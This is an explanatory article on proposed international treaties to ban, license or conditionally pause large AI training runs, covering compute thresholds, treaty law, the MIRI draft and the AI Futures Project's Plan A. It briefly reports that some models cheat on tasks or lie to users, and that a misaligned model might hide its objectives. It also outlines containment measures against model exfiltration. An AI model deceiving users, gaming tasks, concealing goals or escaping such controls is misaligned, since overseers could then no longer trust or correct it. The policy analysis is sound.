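# International agreements to halt or regulate large AI training runs

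## What a large training run is, and how states restrict an activity together

International agreements to halt or regulate large AI training runs are proposed treaties under which states would jointly ban, license or report the computations that produce the most capable AI models. No agreement between states limits AI training today. The proposals come mostly from researchers and campaign groups who expect AI to become dangerous within years, through misuse or loss of human control, and doubt that any one state would hold back while its rivals continued. Some of them want to ban every run above a fixed size, while others prefer licences, or a pause that takes effect when agreed conditions arise. Critics reject any such treaty.

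Much of the relevant experience comes from shared domains, which are areas or resources under no single state's accepted jurisdiction, such as the high seas, the deep seabed, outer space and Antarctica. States have banned mining in Antarctica, spent decades on rules for mining the seabed, and suspended commercial whaling. Data centres, unlike these domains, are on a state's territory, but these cases are still the closest available examples of governments trying to restrain a potentially profitable activity together.

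### Inside a training run

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern that engineers choose in advance. A training run is the computation that gives those numbers their values. The computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in the output, slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the data is mostly text, and the basic task is to predict what comes next.

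Engineers therefore never write a model's behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. (Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) It puts the number of parameters at hundreds of billions to trillions, and argues that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. This is partly why so many proposals focus on the training run, because it is easier to measure what goes into a model than to predict what the model will be able to do.

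Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of general data. They then adapt it in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Drafters of a legal limit must decide whether to count both stages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually added only about 1% to the computation. That advice is now outdated because post-training can use much more computation. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took this as further evidence of a shift across the industry. A treaty that counted only pre-training would miss a growing part of the work. The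 preamble to the European Union's AI Act already favours counting computation cumulatively across both stages.

### Why size is counted in FLOP

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second completes about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 2×10^25 FLOP would need roughly 105,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips working for ten and a half weeks. Real runs need more chip time because chips spend part of their time below full speed. A developer can also reach the same total by running fewer chips for longer, so a limit on the size of runs does not by itself limit the size of data centres.

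Measuring a training run by its computation has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can estimate the amount before the run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be capable of. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. The regulator can then set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a run is banned, licensed or reported. Because computation costs money, a high threshold leaves out small firms and most universities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that a threshold applies whatever the danger turns out to be, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities cannot catch failures that nobody has thought to test for.

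The case for treating size as a sign of capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found across many models that as training computation grows, the model's error on its prediction task, called the loss, falls fairly regularly. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong objectives. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more. The later steps of this argument are weaker than the measured link between computation and loss. Lower loss does not always bring useful skill, and risk also depends on who has the model and how well society can defend itself.

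Heim and Koessler call training computation a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter, after which regulators should test the model itself to decide what safeguards it needs. The two best-known legal thresholds broadly followed that pattern. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. Neither forbade a run because of its size, and a treaty that did so would rely much more on the proxy.

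There are already signs that the link between size and capability is weakening. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals, despite its record pre-training. How long a limit could last depends partly on how quickly this link weakens, which a later section discusses.

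### How large the runs are

Most public figures for training computation come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of AI models. It estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimates about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, some 24 times as much, and in mid-2026 it described that training run as the largest known. Since 2020, the computation used to train frontier language models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, has grown roughly fivefold a year.

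Ostrovsky calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if every person on Earth performed one operation a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 400 million years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million.

All of these are estimates, and some are weak. The Grok 4 figure depends largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may estimate the figure from test scores. Its researchers checked this method against models of known size and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also listed 22 models that they could not confidently place below 10^25 FLOP. There appears to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the parameters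 private. Outsiders therefore cannot currently say with confidence which companies would have broken a given limit.

A single site can now easily do a training run that was exceptional a few years ago. According to Lee (2025), the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI also estimates that the final training runs of released models took only about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research, and a limit on the size of single runs might leave much of that work untouched.

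### The life of a treaty

States negotiate a text and adopt it by consensus or by a vote, which at a conference requires by default two-thirds of the states present and voting. States then sign the treaty, but for most major treaties this does not yet bind them, though the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that a signatory must in good faith refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, and the interval before ratification gives its government time to obtain approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force and binds those that have ratified it.

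A treaty can take years to enter into force. States negotiated the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which contains the rules on treaties, over two conference sessions in 1968 and 1969. They adopted it on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals took less time, entering into force on its target date of 1 January 1989.

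Treaties differ in which states, and how many, must ratify them before they enter into force. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, the tobacco control convention needed 40 ratifications and the statute of the International Criminal Court 60. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear research or power reactors. It has still not entered into force. This requirement ensures that states are not bound by the treaty while an important state stays outside it, but it also lets any one of the 44 hold up the treaty for everyone.

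Consensus rules have the same effect at other stages. A decision by consensus passes only if no participating state formally objects, so each state has a veto, however small its stake. A state can block the text during negotiation and, where the treaty also requires consensus for later decisions, can block a tighter limit or the lifting of an old one. Voting removes the veto, but an outvoted state can still decline to ratify. Drafters therefore have to choose between a text weak enough for every state to accept and a stronger one that the states with most to lose may never join.

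Treaties also need a way to change. Ordinary amendments are slow because they generally bind only the states that accept them, so drafters often put technical details in an annex with a faster procedure. Under the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, for example, a change to most annexes takes effect after a year for every party that has not lodged an objection. Objecting lets a state stay in the treaty while escaping a particular decision. (A state may also object to another state's reservation, a statement made on joining a treaty that tries to exempt the joining state from part of it.) Governments tend to keep control of the numbers that burden them most. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the parties could alter a state's emissions target only with that state's written consent. Governments may therefore resist putting a compute threshold in an annex that is easy to change,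 even though Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed figure to go out of date and want experts to revise it regularly.

Review is a broader reconsideration of a treaty, and it can come early. Industrialised states strongly disliked the seabed-mining rules in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, so governments negotiated a supplementary agreement in 1994, before the convention had entered into force.

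Withdrawal is the last step and is usually lawful. A party to the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it must wait until the conflict is over. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, and the UN Secretary-General concluded that it could not leave unless every other party agreed. In an agreement on AI training, the notice period would determine how much warning the remaining parties had before a rival that withdrew could lawfully start a large run.

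### Four forms of restraint

States can restrain an activity in several ways, and arguments about AI treaties often run them together.

| Form | What states agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A ban with no end date, though it may be open to review | The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines |
| Moratorium | A ban meant to be temporary, ending on a date, at a review or when a condition is met | The pause on commercial whaling agreed in 1982 |
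| Pre-regulation | Rules and permits agreed before an activity begins on a commercial scale | The rules for mining the deep seabed |
| Notification without limits | A duty to report an activity, with no ceiling on it | The 1974 convention on registering objects launched into space |

Proposals to ban runs above a fixed size come closest to prohibition. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring starting at 10^22. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their ban is strictly a moratorium, because they intend it to last only until developers can build superintelligence safely. But they give no date, think that could take decades, and would have the ban continue by default until then. The nearest precedent is Antarctica, where governments negotiated rules for mining and then replaced them with a ban that has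 no end date.

Licensing large training runs would be a form of pre-regulation, in which states agree on rules before an industry starts operating. Seabed mining is the longest test of whether they can finish the rules in time. A moratorium is a conditional pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one called a "Compute Pause Button", which would temporarily halt training above a threshold. The 1982 moratorium on whaling is still in place, long after the review that was meant to reconsider it, and some states have continued whaling despite it. Opponents of a treaty on training reject all three forms of restriction, but many of their objections would not apply to notification, which lets each state train whatever it likes as long as it tells the others.

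## The case for banning training runs above a fixed size

People who want a fixed ceiling on training runs worry about controlling new models as well as predicting what they will be able to do. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model far more capable than humans pursues the aims its developers intended, a problem researchers call alignment. Developers who keep enlarging their runs could therefore build superintelligence before they know how to control it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think this would plausibly lead to human extinction, in which case nobody could correct the mistake.

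Their argument does not depend on disaster being likely. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and note that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less probable and far less deadly, such as those in the nuclear industry. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and experts disagree widely. But even someone who put the chance at 1% would have a reason to support a ban if it lowered the risk without creating comparable dangers.

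### Why supporters think licences are not enough

Licensing requires someone who can tell safe projects from unsafe ones. Scher and colleagues think no one can, because regulators know no more than developers do about aligning a very capable model. A regulator could set tests, but the hardest problems may appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Passing at one size would then be weak evidence that a larger model is safe. Developers already struggle with easier problems. Users can still trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on their tasks or lie to users.

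Another option is to continue until clear warning signs appear and stop then. The drafters reply that waiting would make governments' job harder, because once a dangerous model exists, they would have to control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones. A model that could do AI research might also find ways to train its successors with less computation, which would undermine any computation limit. Meanwhile, more chips would have spread around the world, some perhaps into secret state facilities.

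Some developers hope AI systems could do the alignment research, so that a short pause would be enough. Automating this research was a goal of OpenAI's former Superalignment team and, in 2025, a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work but think it would be irresponsible to rely on it, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones may be misaligned. They therefore want an agreement that could last for decades, which leaders could shorten if the problem turned out to be easier than feared.

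The drafters would prefer limits based on what models can do, so their case for a fixed limit on training size would weaken if researchers learned to predict dangerous abilities before training.

### From the 2023 draft to the 2025 one

Proposals for a numerical ban predate the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulating those above 10^21. (One version names only Miotti, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists Wasil as a co-author.) A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), recommended the same starting figure. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, Miotti and Wasil would have allowed one international consortium to develop models above the limit.

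Miotti wanted to ban possession and use as well as development. This would have made it illegal to use GPT-4, if public estimates of its size are right. The draft left inspections and the enforcement agency to later negotiations. It would have taken effect after two ratifications and been reviewed at least once a year, because Miotti expected the limit would have to come down as algorithms improved.

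Scher and colleagues kept the figure of 10^24 but worked out in detail how states might enforce it. They released their draft in November 2025 and published it again in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, on the website of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They describe their numbers as best guesses and expect governments to negotiate the real text.

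### What the 2025 draft would require

Article I forbids each party to develop superintelligence or to let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains beyond the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would then only have to show that a developer had broken a limit.

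Article III creates the organisation that would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections and update the definitions. The body's head could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

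Article IV bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and creates what amounts to a strict licensing system for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The state must first report the expected computation and give the Technical Body access to the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, on site, and developers may use only familiar methods, from an approved list. If the Technical Body finds worrying abilities during training, it can order a pause. It can exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects.

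A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to the post-training of models that already exist when the agreement starts. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each. They had published the parameters of many of these models, so nobody could recall them. Under the limit, people could keep using existing models but could not lawfully make large changes to them.

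Articles V to VII cover the hardware. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to register every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, and the Technical Body would have to approve any transfer. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would check how each cluster was being used, by methods discussed in a later section, and the owner would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips.

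The restrictions on research are harder to accept. Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the ban on training would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the requirement by a factor of about seven.

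Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor the employment of some of them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this look feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

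Article X protects whistleblowers and allows inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, largely avoids this problem. It leaves the decision to a majority of a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. But the United States and China may not want to join a body that can outvote them. The MIRI draft instead lets them use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

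Article XI would give a party accused of a breach five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Article XII allows any party to act against a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. Parties would normally first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or if there was too little time, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb a data centre. The attacking state would have to give its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack, but the United States and China, the states most able to carry one out, could each veto a finding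 against themselves.

The last three articles deal with changes over time. The Technical Body would test new models to see whether the limits needed adjusting. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, without ratification by the other parties. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could still attack the project under Article XII.

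### How long a forbidden run would take

A simple calculation shows why the draft limits unmonitored clusters as well as training runs. Suppose each H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is roughly 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them together perform 6.4×10^15. To reach 10^22 FLOP they need

10^22 ÷ (6.4×10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Ten thousand H100s could do it in about three days.

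Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips would take less time, 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the main ban, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at half their top speed. On either set of assumptions, someone with an unregistered cluster could do a run that should have been reported, but would struggle to break the main ban. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is easier to evade. Sixteen chips would reach it in about six months, or about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, so a small group could substantially change a published model on hardware that nobody has to register.

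The operator of the larger cluster, however, could finish a forbidden run within the five days that Article XI allows for an explanation, which is one reason the drafters want inspectors to have continuous access to big facilities. A run that only just passed 10^24 FLOP would probably not be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, but the same cluster could pass 10^25 in a month.

### Why the proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000

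Other authors have suggested much higher limits. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) uses an example with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^25 FLOP as a threshold that regulatory proposals use to trigger closer scrutiny. The last column of the table uses the chip speed from the calculation above.

| Proposal | Training limit | Oversight begins at | Time to reach the limit on 10,000 H100s |
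|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, cited from other proposals | – | 29 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP, as an example | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

The limits differ most in how much of today's AI development they would stop. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent developers from training models as large as several they have already released, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is about twice the estimated size of the Grok 4 run, the largest known in mid-2026, so it would allow runs of today's sizes but block the next large increase.

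The lower limit also leaves more margin for improvements in algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 1,000 in a little over six years. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 would have become about nine times more permissive between 2023 and 2025, yet Scher and colleagues kept the figure Miotti had used, which makes the choice of number look somewhat arbitrary.

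The proposals also differ in what else they restrict. Aguirre's example limits both the computation used to train a model and the speed at which anyone may run it, which is capped at 10^20 FLOP per second. If a small model learns from the output of a larger one, he counts the training of both. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the same speed as a possible limit on clusters. That is about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed, whereas the MIRI draft would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Some proposals set an even lower training limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one by Bilge that would reserve all work above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory.

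Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model. They choose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Someone who put more weight on the benefits of larger models could accept the rest of their argument and still prefer a higher limit.

### States that stay outside

One objection is that countries outside the agreement would carry on and overtake those that had stopped. In a post answering this objection, the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a partial agreement would slow the most careful developers while reckless ones continued, and that a single project outside it could cause the catastrophe the others were trying to prevent. The team also acknowledges that researchers might move to countries without restrictions, member states might hide their own projects there,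 and companies facing cheaper foreign competition would press their governments to stay out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a pause by both countries, without wider enforcement, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before others caught up.

Their main reply is that outsiders would not have the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Three companies dominate the supply of the specialised memory that AI chips use. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. *How to Catch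 a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found export controls on AI chips in only three, including the MIRI draft.

The coalition would also give states reasons to join. Members could use supervised computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical and financial help. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and a ban on selling their AI services to members. Anyone from a member state who helped with prohibited research abroad would be breaking the law. The attacks allowed by Article XII would be a last resort.

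This is a good answer for a country that has few chips and cannot make its own. It does not work if the United States or China stays out, and even if both joined, it would become less effective as algorithms improved. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out its advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years. Sanctions can also fail, as they did with North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

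### The costs, and who supports a ban

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the ban's drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of more capable models, AI companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. They consider the present course more dangerous, even when it comes to misuse of power, because a company that controlled a superintelligence could put enormous power in the hands of between one and ten people. They assume that developers would otherwise reach superintelligence. If that is a long way off, the ban would still do harm immediately, but its benefit would be much less certain.

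They also say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI replies in its *Summary* of the draft that many policies lack support until something suddenly changes, such as a crisis or a surge of public concern. It describes a gradual route in which the two countries would first jointly commit not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

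Campaigners have moved closer to the drafters' position since 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask for a ban. In October 2025 a new statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement sets no limit on training runs, so its signatories have not endorsed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, military attacks on data centres or restrictions on research.

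## The case for licensed training and pauses on agreed conditions

Supporters of a ban think no regulator can yet tell a safe training run from a dangerous one. Others think regulators can learn to tell the difference, or can at least spot trouble early enough to stop it. They would let developers keep training large models under supervision until an agreed condition is met. Their proposals differ on who decides whether the condition has been met and how much training must then stop.

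### A pause when auditors find unacceptable risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a pause would depend on the results of audits. Anyone training a model above a compute threshold, whether a company or an army, would have to let auditors examine it during development. The proposal leaves the threshold, and the method of counting compute, to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and several other governments have set up to test advanced models.

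The institutes would also assess each model's risk by testing it at intervals during development. They would have access to its inner workings as well as its answers, and would look for signs that people could misuse it or lose control of it. They could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk stays below a set level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for new reactors, for example, is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, but there is no accepted way to calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Private firms could handle the less sensitive audits, which would cover a developer's protection against theft and its procedures for managing risk.

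If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause work on that model. Other developers could continue, whereas the "Compute Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would stop them all.

This would be a demanding job for the institutes. The most intrusive tests expose secrets, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, and each side would have to accept the other's findings. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. A government keen to stay ahead would also control the body that could stop its own companies. Under the proposal, an international institution might carry out inspections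 to reduce suspicion, but states would still be responsible for enforcing any pause.

### Plan A, a pause at a level chosen in advance

The AI Futures Project, a US research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its Plan A in July 2026. The plan would stop progress at a chosen level of capability, whether or not an audit or anyone else had found a problem. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, in a year-by-year scenario where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's main fear is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, described the aim as spreading that development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

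Gan (2026) summarises the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's study of such deals. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when models match top human experts, and restart it in 2040. There is also an earlier, shorter halt. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world then stops new training runs while governments negotiate the joint rules. People could presumably keep using existing models, because the halt would probably rely on checks that data centres were running models and not training them.

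The rules depend on controlling chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but speaks only for himself, describes the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check that they did. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, though that figure depends on verification methods discussed in a later section.

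Large training runs would resume in these data centres in the early 2030s. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the models and sell access to them, but under a limit on capability that both countries raised together. The two governments would stop raising the limit when models matched the best human experts.

The authors chose this level because they think people could still contain such models even if some had the wrong objectives. Guards would search people leaving the data centres for storage devices. Outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's parameters would take decades, and models from other companies and countries would monitor for suspicious behaviour. Under these precautions, huge numbers of AI researchers would work on alignment. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the pause has to come before one is built.

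The plan aims for a restart in 2040, but the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Solving alignment is therefore a relaxation condition, which must be met before states raise or lift a limit. Kokotajlo expects this to take years and is not sure that even a decade would be enough. A capable model with the wrong objectives might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers could not count on finding and fixing each fault. They might also have to abandon some runs and start again with a different design.

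Alexander gives several reasons not to pause for fifty years. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. Russia, for example, suspended its participation in the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed could support a secret project, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a university train a dangerous model. A long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. Gan's calculations suggest that even a five-year pause may be too long for the agreement to survive, for reasons that a later section explains.

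Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, but would have to publish what those companies did in their research data centres, including their model designs and training methods. This would help other companies and countries catch up, which Plan A favours because it warns against one government or a few companies controlling the best AI. If the agreement broke down, its members would destroy the computing power added since it began. Each country could hold a switch that disabled its rival's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

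The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if they did. He now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. These are one group's judgments about unprecedented events, and the scenario assumes an unusually wise American government. The scenario is mainly useful for showing how many separate things an agreed pause would need.

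### Licences from an international body

Governments could also supervise large training runs without planning a general pause. In an AI Futures Project estimate that Gan uses as a worked example, unrestrained development over 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. Gan makes clear that the numbers are guesses, but they help explain why the AI Futures Project wants more than supervision. Someone who thought the starting risk was 5% might find a similar reduction sufficient.

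Trager and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) is one of the more detailed licensing proposals. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes it, a new International AI Organisation would set standards and certify countries that met them. Firms would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to firms without a licence. Certified countries would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

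That last rule gives countries a reason to join. If the United States and China both took part, a country outside the scheme would lose access to much of the market. The European Union's AI Act similarly keeps systems that break its rules out of the EU market. Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that treaties had been more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included means of enforcement, which is some evidence for relying on trade. Certifying countries also lets national authorities license companies, and governments may accept this more readily than having foreign officials decide what their companies can train.

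Other proposals would allow only one developer to carry out training runs above a certain size. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) describes an international body that would develop the most advanced models on behalf of its members. Bilge's proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation forbids everyone, including its joint laboratory, from training above 2.5×10^25 FLOP. That limit is only slightly above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and the Grok 4 run was about 20 times the limit. The treaty would therefore ban today's largest runs, even though it provides for supervised development.

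Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) proposes limits based on levels of risk instead of FLOP. Above one level, only a joint laboratory could develop models, and above a higher level, nobody could until adequate safeguards existed. This avoids a FLOP threshold that would go out of date, though someone would have to measure the risk.

Access to chips could also be a reward for following the rules. Under Plan A, countries other than the United States and China would accept the joint rules in return for data centres on their territory, use of the models and a share of the wealth from AI. They would have very little say in the rules. Alexander describes their inclusion as a nice gesture because he thinks no other country could do much with AI alone, though governments in Europe or India might disagree.

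Many writers compare the proposed bodies to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A United Nations conference approved the agency's statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded its role, which shows that states can create a technical agency and give it more to do later. IAEA experts also visit nuclear facilities, read the procedures and interview staff to find out whether safety comes first in practice, and auditors could do much the same at an AI company.

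The comparison with the IAEA does not extend to licensing. National regulators license nuclear reactors, and the IAEA cannot refuse a country permission to build one. An international body that approved individual training runs would therefore need more authority than the IAEA has. The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues, which would certify governments, would be closer to the IAEA. Nuclear regulators also know much about how reactors fail, while no AI regulator has comparable knowledge of the models it would license.

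### What AI companies have asked for and what they have done

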